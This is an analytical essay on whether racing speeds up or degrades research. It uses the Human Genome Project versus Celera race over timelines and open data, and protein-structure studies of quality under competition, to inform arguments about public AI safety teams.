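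Progress may also help safety research directly. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe, and go on to oppose, an argument for racing which holds that researchers need powerful AI systems to study and that such systems could do some of the safety research themselves. If so, slowing development would also slow safety research. Testing a finished system before releasing it would still take time, however good the research is.

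Recent models don't settle the matter. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) concludes that rival powers will reduce safety to the minimum, but only if making AI safe slows the growth of its abilities. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) assumes that knowledge about safety grows at a fixed rate, so it can't account for a public team that speeds up that growth.

Such a team could do more good than one that tries to win. Suppose the leader is 0.6 ahead of a hostile company, and public researchers publish methods that reduce k from 1 to one third. If the researchers stay out of the race, the leader can choose complete safety. If they also enter it as a fully hostile team 0.2 behind the leader, the leader's safety is 0.6, the same as if they had done nothing.

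Safety research can backfire. *Safety Not Guaranteed* describes "risk compensation", in which making the most dangerous version of a technology somewhat safer tempts states to use it instead of a less dangerous one. Research that makes precautions easier for every version is less likely to have this effect than research that makes only the most dangerous version acceptable.

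## The human genome race: what happened to the dates

In their race to sequence human DNA, the Human Genome Project and Celera both announced target dates and later changed them, so we can check who sped up and when. Celera entered the race in 1998, when the public team had already been working for eight years. The case is therefore better evidence of how a public team responds to a private rival than of the reverse, although the public project also both helped and hurt Celera considerably.

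### Reading three billion letters

DNA is a long molecule made of four kinds of chemical unit called bases, written A, C, G and T. Sequencing means finding the order of the bases. The human genome, a full set of human DNA, has about 3 billion bases, but the machines of the 1990s could read only a few hundred at a time. Laboratories therefore broke many copies of the DNA into random short pieces, read the pieces and used a computer to join the ones that overlapped. Biologists call this shotgun sequencing.

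Whole-genome shotgun sequencing works badly on repetitive DNA. About half of the human genome consists of sequences that appear in similar form in many places, compared with about 2% of a typical bacterium's genome, as Sulston explains in *The Common Thread* (2002), a memoir of the public project. A piece from one of these repeats may seem to overlap with pieces from all over the genome, so the computer may join stretches that belong far apart.

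The Human Genome Project dealt with this by working clone by clone. Its laboratories cut the genome into fragments of about 150,000 bases and grew each fragment in bacteria, which copied it. They worked out where each fragment, or clone, belonged in the genome and chose a set of clones that overlapped only slightly. Then they shotgun-sequenced the clones one at a time. Mapping the clones was slow, but the computer had to assemble only a small stretch at a time, and the laboratories could check their work as they went and divide it between countries.

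Celera planned to do without the map. It would use the whole-genome shotgun method, which meant breaking up the entire genome at once and relying on computing power to reassemble it. Craig Venter, the biologist who led Celera, had used this method to sequence a bacterium with 1.8 million bases in 1995, after the government refused to fund the attempt. In 1996, two other scientists proposed using it on the human genome. The public project's scientists rejected the idea, mainly because of the repeats. One of the two who had proposed it later went to work for Celera.

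Either method first produces a draft, which covers most of the genome but has gaps and errors. The public project defined its draft as at least 90% of the genome at an accuracy of at least 99%. A finished sequence has no more than one error in 10,000 bases and no gaps that anyone knows how to close. Staff had to do much of the finishing by hand, and Sulston estimates that finishing took up at least half the cost. Celera did not intend to finish its sequence. Newspapers nevertheless compared Celera's 2001 target for a draft with the public project's 2005 target for a finished sequence.

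### How the timetable changed

The public project began in 1990 as a fifteen-year programme with a budget of about $3 billion. Its managers spent the early years on maps, better methods and the genomes of simpler organisms such as yeast and a roundworm.

On 8 May 1998, news spread that Venter had private money to sequence the human genome in three years. The money came from Perkin-Elmer, the owner of ABI, which made the sequencing machines in almost all genome laboratories. Sulston puts the sum at $300 million or more, while the Financial Times' *Rival strategies race to unravel genetic code* (1998) put it at about $200 million. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of the public project, spent about $170 million on it in 1998, though this also covered much besides human sequencing. Celera was to have 230 of ABI's newest machines. Venter suggested that the public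 laboratories leave the human genome to him and sequence the mouse.

Five days later the Wellcome Trust, a British medical charity, doubled its funding for human sequencing at the Sanger Centre near Cambridge, which Sulston directed. This raised the centre's share of the genome from a sixth to a third. On 14 September, American officials presented a new five-year plan, which Goodman (1998), in *The Human Genome Project Aims for 2003*, described as bold. They aimed to have a draft by the end of 2001 and a finished sequence by the end of 2003, two years earlier than previously planned. At that point, the world's public laboratories had finished about 6% of the genome.

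The timetable changed again within six months. In February 1999, leaders of the five largest public laboratories agreed in Houston to concentrate on the draft, and in March they announced that it would be ready in spring 2000. The NIH gave three American laboratories $81.6 million for the next ten months, and the Department of Energy put $40 million into its own sequencing institute. The Wellcome Trust planned to give the Sanger Centre another $77 million over the following year, according to the Progress Educational Trust, a British charity that reports on genetics. The laboratories then raised their coverage of the genome from about 10% to more than 90% in roughly fifteen months.

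The two teams announced their drafts together on 26 June 2000 and published them in separate journals in February 2001. The public project finished its sequence in 2003 and published refinements until 2004.

| Date | Team | Draft | Finished sequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target set in 1990 | Public project | None planned | 2005 |
| Target set in May 1998 | Celera | 2001 | None planned |
| Target set in September 1998 | Public project | End of 2001 | End of 2003 |
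| Target set in March 1999 | Public project | Spring 2000 | 2003 |
| Outcome | Public project | June 2000 | 2003 |
| Outcome | Celera | June 2000 | None |

In March 1999, the public project moved the target date for its draft about eighteen months earlier but left the date for the finished sequence unchanged. At the height of the race, the project largely reordered its work to give biologists a rough version of the whole genome before perfecting any part of it. Because a draft has no natural end point, the two teams could choose a day to declare theirs complete.

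### Did Celera speed up the public project?

Several people inside the public project thought Celera's announcement led the project to plan a fast draft. Mark Guyer, an assistant director of the NIH's genome institute, told Time magazine in early 1999 that the plan "would not have happened had it not been for the Celera announcement". Sulston recalls that within a week of the news, the heads of the public laboratories were arguing about whether to switch to a fast draft. His account is more convincing on this point because he disliked Celera and had little reason to give it credit.

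The public project's leaders were afraid of losing their funding. The New York Times had suggested that Congress might ask why it should keep paying if a company was going to finish first, and in June 1998 a congressional subcommittee held a hearing on the matter. In May 1999 Francis Collins, who headed the NIH's genome institute, told the project's foreign partners that the year would be make-or-break. Congress ended up increasing the funding.

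The Wellcome Trust could also have reacted differently. Michael Morgan, a senior official there, at first feared that its governors would see no point in paying for something a company was about to do. Sulston told them that a strong public team was now essential to keep the sequence free for everyone, and they approved the money. Funders who only wanted the sequence to exist might well have pulled out, so Celera's entry led to more public spending partly because these funders cared about who would control it.

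#### Would it have happened anyway?

The Sanger Centre had been preparing its bid for months, although the Wellcome Trust's decision looks like a response to Celera. yourgenome's *Why was there a race to sequence the human genome?* calls the timing a coincidence. The bid was also meant to match large American commitments that the centre expected later in 1998. *The Bermuda Triangle* (Maxson Jones, Ankeny and Cook-Deegan, 2018) notes that the NIH and the Wellcome Trust together paid for 90% of the public project's human sequencing. If Sulston remembers correctly, both were considering spending more before they had heard of Celera.

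A new timetable was due that year anyway, because the old five-year plan was ending and American officials were about to review pilot projects that had tested large-scale human sequencing since 1996. In the National Human Genome Research Institute's *Genome Project Leaders Announce Intent to Finish Sequencing the Human Genome* (1998), officials credited eighteen months of planning and did not mention Celera. They had a motive for leaving the company out, since critics were accusing them of being slow. The planning had begun before Celera's announcement, but scientists sketched out the new goals at a meeting about three weeks after it, where they argued about whether to give in to the pressure for a quick draft.

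The plan, *New Goals for the U.S. Human Genome Project* (Collins, Patrinos, Jordan and colleagues, 1998), attributed the earlier date to better technology and growing experience. The project's record supports this. Its 1993 goal was to sequence 80 million bases from all organisms by 1998, and its laboratories sequenced 291 million. They also mapped 52,000 markers along the human genome, when the goal was 30,000. A team that beat its targets by this much might well have finished before 2005 even without a rival.

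Zerbino, Frankish and Flicek (2020), in *Progress, Challenges, and Surprises in Annotating the Human Genome*, report that the Human Genome Project sequenced less than 15% of the genome in eleven years, until competition from Celera led to a large increase in resources. That figure is a poor guide to how fast the project would have gone without Celera, because its managers had deliberately left most of the human sequencing until after the maps and the smaller genomes were done.

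#### New machines and new money

The strongest rival explanation is that ABI's new machines would have sped up the work anyway. Older models separated DNA in slabs of gel, which staff had to prepare and load by hand. The new ones drew each sample through a fine tube, or capillary, and worked several times faster with less labour. Public laboratories had known about this technology for some time, and ABI developed it partly to meet their demand for an alternative to gels. The laboratories would certainly have bought some of the machines.

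It is less clear that they would have bought so many of the new machines so quickly. Each cost $300,000. Eric Lander, who ran the genome centre at the Whitehead Institute in Massachusetts, ordered 125. At full price, that order would cost $37.5 million, more than the $34.9 million his laboratory received in the March 1999 awards. The Sanger Centre initially ordered 30 and kept about 140 of the older machines running. So the new technology could speed up the project this much only if the budget also increased.

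The laboratories needed to sequence much faster even to meet the old deadline of 2005. In October 1998, they could sequence about 90 million bases a year and had about 2.8 billion left to finish. They would have had to average about 390 million a year to finish by the end of 2005, and about 540 million to finish by the end of 2003. Falling costs would have made some of this increase possible. Sulston reports that the price of sequencing a base with the older gel method fell from about $0.75 to under $0.15 in five years, while the main laboratories' output rose twentyfold.

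#### The plan that funders turned down

The public project could have chosen to go faster years before Celera existed. Robert Waterston ran a large sequencing laboratory at Washington University in St. Louis. On a flight home from visiting Sulston in the autumn of 1994, he estimated that their two laboratories and a third could sequence the human genome in five years, starting in 1996. They would first produce a version with 99.9% accuracy and perfect it later. Waterston expected each laboratory to need about $20 million a year.

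Sulston asked British funders for £147.2 million over seven years to complete a third of the genome. The Wellcome Trust gave about £60 million, enough for a sixth, and the government's Medical Research Council added £10 million, part of it for the roundworm. Waterston received a quarter of what he had requested for the first year. His reviewers thought it would be a mistake to spend heavily on existing methods when better ones might be available in three years.

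Sulston still thinks this was a big mistake. Mike Dexter, who later became director of the Wellcome Trust, replies that much of the money would have gone on outdated machines and expensive chemicals. Lander thought that the two laboratories had not automated their work enough to expand so quickly, and Collins wanted more laboratories to prove that they could produce high-quality sequence before anyone tried a draft.

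If Sulston and Waterston were right, a public project with enough money and no rival could have produced a nearly complete sequence by about 2001, of better quality than the drafts of June 2000. In that case, Celera's main effect was to give the funders a reason to pay for something they could have had anyway. But by 1998 most of the objections had weakened, because sequencing was cheaper, more laboratories had automated, and the pilot projects had shown that they could produce finished human sequence. The funders might have agreed to a faster timetable that year even without Celera.

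The change of March 1999 is harder to explain without the race. The Progress Educational Trust reported that the project's leaders credited the efficiency and accuracy their laboratories had reached in the last year of the pilot projects, while some other researchers credited the competition. Sulston himself said the private effort had helped in "raising the temperature". The leaders had published a timetable only months earlier, when they already knew about the new machines and the progress of the pilots. Sulston writes that he backed the faster draft partly because publishing the sequence would stop companies from patenting it, though they could still patent uses of it. Waterston, who had proposed a draft in 1994, now doubted that the laboratories could do it in time.

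The race also changed how the public laboratories worked. The five largest reported their output to each other every week and forecast what they would produce next, and the Sanger Centre had to triple its output in less than a year. Most of the money went to a few big laboratories. Smaller ones in the United States, and partners in Germany, France and Japan, learned of the new deadline only when it became public and had to keep up or lose their share of the work.

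### How the public project affected Celera

Celera could hardly have started in 1998 without the public effort. Venter had developed a fast way of finding genes while working at the NIH, and the non-profit institute he founded afterwards was sequencing part of a human chromosome for the public project. Michael Hunkapiller, the head of ABI, had been a key figure in the university laboratory that invented the automated sequencer. The public laboratories then bought ABI's machines for years, which helped pay for the faster model Celera relied on.

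Celera could also use the public data as soon as they came out, and its scientists combined the public sequence with their own. The public laboratories got none of Celera's human data during the race, although Venter had initially promised to release them every three months. This resembles the one-way leak in Naseem's model, where the company responds by doing more research. Celera may instead have used the public data to do less sequencing of its own, but either way the data helped it finish sooner.

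Celera announced its draft about eleven months ahead of its original schedule, which was three years from May 1998, or spring 2001. The public data probably account for part of this. The rest could be due to the new machines, or to the public project's decision to aim for spring 2000, which meant Celera would probably come second if it kept to its own schedule. The available evidence is not enough to separate these causes.

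Free public data limited what Celera could charge, which should have made the race less attractive to investors. If it did, the effect was too weak to stop them. Eisenberg and Nelson report that the stock market valued Celera at more than $2 billion at the end of 1999, nine months after the public project announced its faster draft.

Perkin-Elmer, Celera's parent company, also had an unusual reason to enter the race. It would control the most complete version of the human genome if Celera won, and the public laboratories would have to buy its machines if they tried to keep up. Tony White, the chief executive, later said that "we set off an arms race", in which even the government had to buy new equipment. The division that made the machines reported sales of more than $1 billion in the year after Celera's launch. For a time it could barely meet demand, and each side complained that it was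 favouring the other. A company that sells equipment to its rivals can profit from a race even if it loses, so Celera's persistence is weak evidence about whether a public competitor would discourage an ordinary firm.

Eisenberg and Nelson judged that neither effort "would have achieved as much as quickly without the other," but they did not estimate how much time either side gained. Their judgment is easy to accept for Celera, which depended on the public project for people, machines and data. It is also convincing for the public project's draft, but less so for its finished sequence.

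#### What the two drafts had in common

*Computational comparison of two draft sequences of the human genome* (Aach, Bulyk and colleagues, 2001) compared the public draft with Celera's. Excluding gaps, the public draft had 2.84 billion bases and Celera's had 2.66 billion. The team then looked for 15-letter strings that appeared only once in a draft. About 11% of the strings found in each draft were not found in the other, but the team expected its method to miss 9% of such strings. They estimated that the real difference in content was about 0.14%.

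George Church and the rest of the team found that rivalry had spurred on a public project that might otherwise have been sluggish, according to the Harvard Gazette's *In human genome race, competition spurred better science*. Church said that public managers are highly motivated to make a private resource look less useful and worse value. That is a reasonable account of their motives, but the comparison of the drafts didn't test it, because it measured what the sequences contained, not how fast anyone had worked. The drafts' similarity is also less surprising because Celera's incorporated public data. The comparison does suggest that by the end of 2000, Celera had little raw sequence to sell that biologists could not get free, even if its draft was arranged differently.

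### How much time did the race save?

The June 2000 draft came about five years before the original deadline of 2005. That is the largest speedup anyone could credit to Celera, but the deadline was for a finished sequence. A fairer estimate would compare June 2000 with the date when biologists would have had about 90% of the genome in some usable form without Celera. That date depends on what the public project would have done instead.

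| What the public project might have done without Celera | About 90% available | Time saved by the race |
|---|---|---|
| Finished in 2005, with no separate draft | About 2004 | About 4 years |
| Finished around 2003, with no separate draft | About 2002 | About 2 years |
| Chosen to make a draft by the end of 2001 | End of 2001 | About 18 months |

The dates in the table are rough estimates, but we can check them against a forecast Waterston made in February 1999. The existing method had finished about 15% of the genome, and he thought it could bring that to about half by the end of 2000. At that average pace, the laboratories would have reached 90% around the beginning of 2003, or some time in 2002 if they kept getting faster. His forecast assumed the larger budgets that funders had approved since Celera's launch. If funders approved those budgets only because of Celera, the laboratories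 would have reached 90% later without it.

The 2005 deadline was probably too cautious, given the project's record and the new machines, but Guyer's comment suggests that the managers would not have planned a draft on their own. Two years therefore seems a fair estimate of the time saved on the draft. It could have been as little as one year, if the pilot projects' success would have led the laboratories to speed up anyway, or as much as four.

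The race can have saved at most about two years on the finished sequence, unless the project would otherwise have missed its original deadline. About one year is a reasonable guess, but the evidence is also consistent with no saving. The project's leaders never brought the 2003 date forward, even at the height of the race, and Celera was not competing to produce a finished sequence. The rush to complete the draft may even have delayed the finished sequence, as some of Sulston's colleagues had feared, because it took up staff and machines that could have been used to close gaps.

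The estimate of how much time the race saved on the finished sequence depends mostly on how much extra spending the American agencies had already planned before 8 May 1998. Sulston remembers expecting "serious" commitments but gives no figure. If the agencies had already planned most of the later increase, the race saved little time. If they had planned only a small increase, the saving was probably closer to two years.

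## The human genome race: what happened to open data

The public project gave its DNA data away during the race, while Celera sold access to its own. A few years earlier the roles had been almost reversed, when an American government agency tried to patent human genes and a drug company paid to keep them free to use.

### The gene-fragment patents

Cells use only about 3% of the human genome to make proteins. At the NIH, Venter developed a fast way to find genes by sequencing only short fragments of this part. These fragments, called expressed sequence tags, could identify a gene but usually didn't show what it did.

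In 1991 the NIH applied for patents on 337 of the fragments, as Kabata and Thaldar report in *The human genome as the common heritage of humanity* (2023). The NIH's director, Bernadine Healy, worried that publishing them without patents would make it harder to turn them into products. The Bayh-Dole Act, an American law of 1980, encourages patents on publicly funded research for the same reason. James Watson, who ran the NIH's genome centre, hated the applications and resigned during the dispute. Industry groups feared that the patents would hinder research and make drugs more expensive to develop.

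The NIH's patent applications also made another public agency less open. Maxson Jones and colleagues report that Britain's Medical Research Council was determined to file its own patents in self-defence as long as the American applications were pending. The Council's gene-mapping programme also temporarily cut off access to its fragment data. The American patent office rejected the NIH's applications in 1992, and the NIH gave up on them in 1994.

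By then, private investors had taken up Venter's method. They funded a non-profit institute for him and reserved the commercial rights for a new company, Human Genome Sciences, which gave the drug company SmithKline Beecham exclusive rights to some uses of the data. Another company, Incyte, built a similar database. According to Eisenberg and Nelson, drug companies paid from under $10 million to over $100 million for access to such databases. Universities balked at the contracts, which would have given the database owners a share of the rights to the universities' later discoveries.

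Merck, another drug company, was well behind at least two of the database owners. In 1994 it announced that it would pay Waterston's laboratory to sequence the same kind of fragments and put the results in GenBank within 48 hours. Merck got no special access to the sequences, and by August 1995 the laboratory had released about 163,000 of them from this project, the Merck Gene Index.

Eisenberg (2000), in *Genomics in the public domain*, explains why a company might pay for data its competitors can use. Merck made its money from drugs, so it stood to gain if genetic information was cheap and university scientists did the early research. Publishing the gene fragments might also stop the leading companies from patenting the corresponding genes. Eisenberg notes that companies praising the public domain were often losing the race.

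The Gene Index made the data free, but it was less useful against patents. By 2000, Eisenberg thought published fragments were unlikely to prevent companies from patenting the full genes.

### The Bermuda Principles

From 1992, laboratories working on the public project had to release their data within six months. The delay gave them time to check their results, get some scientific benefit from their work and apply for patents.

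In February 1996, about fifty scientists and officials met in Bermuda to plan the sequencing of the human genome. Sulston and Waterston persuaded them to release data much faster. Under the Bermuda Principles, laboratories would post online every assembled stretch of human DNA longer than 1,000 bases as soon as possible, preferably every day, and send finished sequence to the public databases immediately. The group chose 1,000 bases because shorter stretches were more likely to contain errors, and raised the threshold to 2,000 the following year. The participants also agreed that raw sequence with no evidence of what it did should not be patented.

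Daily release came from research on the roundworm, where Sulston and Waterston had used it to coordinate work and catch mistakes. Laboratories that can see each other's data are less likely to sequence the same region twice. They can also see who is falling behind, and Waterston recalled that unreleased data did not count towards the project. Releasing all data immediately also kept the large laboratories from using their own data before anyone else could.

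Daily release also made some patents harder to get. An invention must be new and not obvious to be patented, so a patent office can reject an application based on "prior art", meaning anything already public. A company could therefore no longer patent a bare sequence that a public laboratory had posted the night before. American law gave the laboratory a year to apply after publishing, so the plan also relied on public researchers choosing not to seek patents.

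The NIH couldn't simply forbid its researchers to patent, because the Bayh-Dole Act gave them the right to own their inventions. Instead it called raw sequence "inappropriate material for patent filing" and warned that it would watch for attempts to patent large blocks of sequence. Its researchers seem to have complied. They could still patent a gene once they knew its function, and some supporters of the Bermuda Principles hoped that freely available sequence would lead to more such patents.

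#### Objections and exceptions

Maynard Olson, who ran a sequencing laboratory at the University of Washington, boycotted the Bermuda meeting. He favoured open data but thought scientists needed more than a day to check whether a machine was working properly. Venter and a colleague accepted that some laboratories might want to release data every night, but objected to forcing all of them to publish unreviewed results.

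In practice, laboratories did not always release data daily. A month before the meeting, Sulston's laboratory was posting unfinished data weekly. In 1997, technical problems limited some laboratories to quarterly releases, the same frequency Celera promised a year later. Some national programmes also gave companies in their own countries limited early access. The public project was still much more open than Celera, mainly because anyone could use its data without a contract.

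Openness could also help the companies it was meant to restrain. Eisenberg describes a public laboratory and a company that have each sequenced a different part of a gene. If the laboratory publishes its part, the company can combine the two and apply for a patent on the whole gene. A competitor that keeps its data secret always knows at least as much as one that publishes. The public project accepted this disadvantage because its main purpose was to help other researchers. Publishing also helped the project politically. When Celera's launch threatened its funding in 1998, its supporters could point to scientists around the world who were already using the data.

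### Drug companies pay for free data

A second group of drug companies went further than Merck. People's DNA differs at many single letters, each called a single nucleotide polymorphism, or SNP. Researchers use SNPs to find genes involved in disease and to predict how patients will respond to a drug. Private firms began collecting SNPs in the mid-1990s. Scientists feared being shut out, so the NIH started paying for a public collection.

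In 1999, ten drug companies and the Wellcome Trust set up the SNP Consortium to find SNPs and put them in the public domain. The companies spent $30 million on it, according to The New Atlantis, which calls this "strategic altruism". The companies wanted to keep smaller firms from owning the SNPs, and they expected drug regulators to trust a genetic test more if outside scientists could check the markers it used.

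The consortium departed from the Bermuda Principles by locating each SNP in the genome before publishing it, because releasing an unmapped SNP might help somebody else patent it. It therefore filed patent applications that it intended to convert into a special kind of public notice. Under American law, the notice counted as prior art from the day of filing, even though outsiders could not read it until later. The consortium released its mapped SNPs every quarter, about three months after finding them. Until then, rivals could not tell which SNPs were still worth trying to patent.

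Scientists who needed the data immediately still had to use private collections. The consortium's method was probably better than daily release at blocking patents but worse at getting data to researchers quickly, so the leaders of a public project with both goals have to decide which matters more.

SmithKline Beecham belonged to the consortium, although it had earlier obtained exclusive rights to Human Genome Sciences' data. It evidently objected to paying for data that somebody else owned, not to private data in general. Companies that used genetic information to develop drugs had good reasons to make it free, unlike companies that sold it.

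### What Celera sold

Leaders of the public project complained that the quarterly data releases Venter had promised were too slow. He replied that "quarterly is a lot closer to nightly than it is to never", but Celera never made the releases.

Celera first gave outside scientists general access in February 2001, as a condition of publishing its genome paper in the journal *Science*. Journals normally expected authors to put DNA sequences in GenBank, but *Science* let Celera keep its sequences on the company's website. Russo reports in *Data-Sharing Forum Attracts a Crowd* that academic scientists could download only one million bases at a time without further permission. The journal's editor, Don Kennedy, called the arrangement "an aberration" but would not rule out another if the public benefit outweighed the harm of setting a precedent.

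Academic scientists could use the data free of charge for non-commercial research and publish their results, but they couldn't pass the data on. Anyone with a commercial purpose had to negotiate a licence. Drug companies paid $5 million to $15 million a year for access, and universities paid $7,500 to $15,000 for each laboratory, according to the economist Heidi Williams in *Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation* (2010).

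These customers were paying partly for Celera's software and its notes on the sequence, which were not free. They were also paying to get the data sooner. Venter said that drug companies knew the data would be public in two years but had signed up because they "didn't want to wait for it".

Celera had lost this advantage by the end of 2003, according to Williams's data. In 2001, only 1,682 of the 27,882 known human genes, or 6%, were available from Celera but not from the public project. The public project sequenced 1,047 of them (62%) in 2002 and the other 635 in 2003.

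Venter lost his job as head of Celera within about eighteen months of the joint announcement of the drafts in June 2000, and the company turned to developing drugs. In April 2005, it announced that it would donate its sequence data to the public databases. The New Atlantis attributes the failure of Celera's original business to the free data. That was probably the main reason, but the whole industry was also losing value. The fifteen largest genomics companies were worth $50 billion in 2000 and $10 billion two years later.

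Celera's product still had value at first, even though the public data was free. Eisenberg and Nelson found that the company had sold access to more universities and public institutions than earlier database owners had, perhaps because competition from GenBank kept its prices down.

### Did Celera's restrictions hold back research?

Williams tested whether restrictions on data slow later research by comparing the 1,682 genes that only Celera had sequenced with 2,851 genes that the public project sequenced in 2001. For each gene, she counted the scientific papers on its links to traits or diseases. She also checked whether researchers had found such a link and whether any laboratory offered a genetic test that used the gene.

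The last column of the table adjusts for how many papers scientists had written about each gene before 2001. It gives the remaining gap as a percentage of the average for all human genes.

| Outcome by 2009 | Celera genes | Public genes from 2001 | Gap after adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers per gene since 2001 | 1.24 | 2.12 | 15% |
| Any reported link to a trait or disease | 40.1% | 56.3% | 35% |
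| A well-established link | 4.6% | 7.3% | 21% |
| Use in a genetic test | 3.0% | 5.4% | 23% |

Williams put the overall shortfall at about 30% in a 2010 draft and at 20% to 30% in the version that the *Journal of Political Economy* published in 2013. The published range is a fair summary, although the gap in papers is below it after the adjustment and the gap in reported links is above it. Based on the unadjusted gaps, there would have been about 1,400 more papers and 40 more genes with a test if the Celera genes had matched the others.

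The most serious problem with this comparison is that the two groups of genes may have differed from the start. Some public laboratories targeted genes they already knew were medically important, so Celera was more likely to be first to sequence the less interesting ones. Celera's genes had attracted fewer papers before anyone sequenced them. Adjusting for the number of earlier papers reduces the problem, but scientists may have had other reasons to expect more from some genes.

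Williams therefore also followed the same genes over time. When the public project sequenced a Celera gene and ended the restrictions on it, researchers published about 0.11 more papers a year on that gene. The average for all genes was 0.24 papers a year. The increase lasted for years, so researchers were not simply holding back finished papers until the restrictions ended.

She then compared Celera genes that became public in 2002 with those that became public in 2003. The two groups had similar numbers of papers before 2001, which suggests that the public project was not choosing the more promising genes first. Researchers soon published about as many papers a year on the later group as on the earlier one, but by 2009 they had found fewer links between the later group and traits or diseases. The results are consistent with one extra year of restrictions leaving research on a gene permanently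 about one year behind.

This is the most convincing of the three comparisons, though earlier papers can't show whether a gene attracted new interest in 2002. If new interest in a gene led public laboratories to sequence it sooner, that interest could also explain the later research. The difference in known links was statistically significant in only some years.

#### Why free access wasn't enough

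The restrictions had a surprisingly large effect, given that academic scientists could use the data for free. Williams suggests that some were unsure what the contract allowed. One scientist she spoke to didn't know whether she could share the data with her own graduate students. Others may have hoped to turn their research into a product, which would have required a licence.

Companies that tried to negotiate a licence before developing a genetic test might have to tell Celera their idea, and Celera developed tests of its own. If they waited until they had developed the test, they would already have spent the money and would be in a weak position to bargain.

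#### What the shortfall leaves out

Some scientists probably worked on other genes instead. If so, the restrictions changed what they studied more than how much research they did. That would still be harmful if they gave up better projects, but the total loss would be smaller than the figures suggest.

Williams also compares restricted data with free data, not with a world in which Celera never existed. Without Celera, nobody would have had the sequences of these genes until the public project reached them. Researchers who accepted Celera's terms got them one or two years sooner. The study therefore doesn't show that Celera's entry slowed research overall. If Celera's entry made the public project faster, the benefit could easily have been larger than the harm.

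It does suggest that the public could have gained by paying Celera to release its data. The price would have been limited, because Celera's exclusive access would end within two years anyway. But a government would have needed to avoid encouraging other companies to lock up data in the hope of being paid to release it.

### Why patents seem to have mattered less

Patents on genes appear to have done less damage than Celera's contracts. Sampat and Williams (2019), in *How Do Patents Affect Follow-On Innovation?*, matched the genes in American patent applications with later research and products. Patented genes had looked more valuable than others even before they were patented, so they compared genes in successful applications with genes in unsuccessful ones. They also used the fact that some patent examiners are stricter than others, which makes the result of an application partly a matter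 of luck. Neither method showed an important average effect of patents on later research or products.

The likely explanation is that a patent gives its owner a legal right but doesn't hide the gene. An academic scientist could read a patented sequence and work on it without asking, and the owner would rarely sue. Celera controlled access to the data, so scientists had to accept its terms before they could begin. This explanation fits surveys that Williams cites, in which many researchers reported finding ways around gene patents, sometimes by ignoring them, but those who couldn't get materials or data often changed their projects.

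An average may not show serious harm in particular cases. For example, the company Myriad Genetics used its patents on two genes linked to breast cancer to stop other laboratories from offering tests of those genes. In 2013, the US Supreme Court ruled in a case against Myriad that nobody can patent DNA in its natural form, as *Intellectual property issues for open science practices in genomic-related health research* explains.

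If gene patents had little effect on most research, the Bermuda Principles probably helped more by giving every scientist the data without a contract than by blocking patents. In that case, the SNP Consortium may have worried too much about patents when it delayed its releases, although it also had to consider lawsuits against its members' drugs, which were far more likely than lawsuits against academics.

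### Did openness spread to private companies?

The public project did little to change Celera's data policy. The company broke its promise to release data every quarter while the public laboratories were posting theirs continuously. It donated its sequence only after the public project had finished, when every gene it had was also in the public data.

Celera gave academics limited access to its data two years before the public project finished. Eisenberg argues that Celera needed to let other scientists examine its data if it wanted them to accept its achievement. A company that hires leading scientists also has to let them earn recognition. These needs gave *Science* some power to demand openness, but the journal used only part of that power and relaxed its usual rules to get Celera's paper.

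Merck and the members of the SNP Consortium were much more open, but they were mainly responding to private databases that threatened to raise their costs. They would have had less reason to pay for public data if nobody had been trying to own it. The public project made their plans easier to carry out because it had built the databases and trained the laboratories that did the work.

Celera's exclusive access ended when it did because the public project kept sequencing. If the public laboratories had stopped in 1998, as Venter had suggested, Celera could have controlled far more than 6% of human genes, and for longer than two years. The public project's speed therefore affected how soon researchers could use the sequence without Celera's permission, as well as how soon the sequence was finished.

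## Whether racing lowered quality and safety: genomes, protein structures and vaccines

The race for the human genome gave researchers a sequence sooner, but the 2000 version was a draft in more than 100,000 pieces. We can't judge from one race whether hurrying usually makes results worse. The best evidence comes from structural biology, where teams have competed in many smaller races and a public archive records the quality of each result.

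### Small races over proteins

Structural biologists work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. They usually grow a crystal of the protein, fire X-rays at it and build a model that fits the pattern of scattered X-rays. Journals require them to deposit the structure in the Protein Data Bank, a free archive. In *Race to the Bottom*, Hill and Stein (2025) used 20,434 of these structures, each the first of its kind, to test whether competition to publish first lowers quality.

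They first estimated each project's potential, meaning how much attention a scientist could have expected it to attract. They predicted how often other papers would cite the structure in its first three years, using facts known beforehand, such as the type of protein, the organism it came from and the number of earlier papers about it. The prediction explains only about 18% of the variation in how highly cited the papers were. A project counted as a race if a second team had already deposited the same or a very similar structure when the first team's became public. They measured speed as the time from the X-ray experiment to the deposit, which leaves out the often slower job of growing the crystal.

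Structural biology is unusual in having objective measures of quality. One is resolution, the size of the finest detail the X-ray data can show, measured in angstroms (ten-billionths of a metre), where smaller is better. Another is how well the model of the protein fits about a tenth of the data, which the scientist sets aside while building it. The third is the number of places where the protein's backbone bends at implausible angles. Hill and Stein combined all three into an index.

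They then compared projects near the top of the range of potential (the 90th percentile) with projects near the bottom (the 10th). About 6% of the low-potential projects were races, and the share was nearly 4 percentage points higher for high-potential ones. Teams finished the high-potential projects about two and a half months sooner than the low-potential ones, which typically took 1.8 years. The high-potential structures were also lower in quality by about two thirds of a standard deviation (a measure of how widely results vary), or roughly a third of an angstrom in resolution. That difference can matter for designing a drug around a protein, which generally requires a resolution of 2.5 angstroms or better. About 35% of the structures from ordinary laboratories fall short of that.

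The gap in quality doesn't seem to arise mainly because important proteins are harder to work on. Larger proteins do tend to be harder, but adjusting for size reduced the gap by only about 10%. The gap also doesn't seem to arise only because careless scientists are drawn to important proteins, since a gap of about half a standard deviation remained when Hill and Stein compared projects led by the same scientist.

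### Laboratories with less to gain from being first

Structural genomics consortia are the most useful comparison for a public project. These publicly funded groups, inspired by the Human Genome Project, try to cover as many kinds of protein as possible. Their staff had less to gain from winning a race. In the sample, they published papers on only 19% of their structures, compared with 83% for other laboratories.

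The table shows how each group's work changed between a low-potential protein and a high-potential one, calculated from Hill and Stein's estimates.

| Measure | Ordinary laboratories | Consortia |
|---|---|---|
| Time from X-ray data to deposit | 2.5 months shorter | 1.8 months longer |
| Quality index (standard deviations) | 0.65 lower | 0.26 lower |

The two groups did work of similar quality on unimportant proteins, but the gap between them grew as the proteins became more important. If important proteins are harder to the same degree for everyone, difficulty accounts for 0.26 of the ordinary laboratories' decline, the same amount as the consortia's decline, and competition accounts for the other 0.39, or about 60%.

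Hill and Stein consider this estimate conservative, since the consortia may have cared a little about being first. It could also be too high. The consortia mostly worked on smaller and less studied proteins, and if they could more easily drop difficult targets, their important structures would look better for reasons unrelated to racing.

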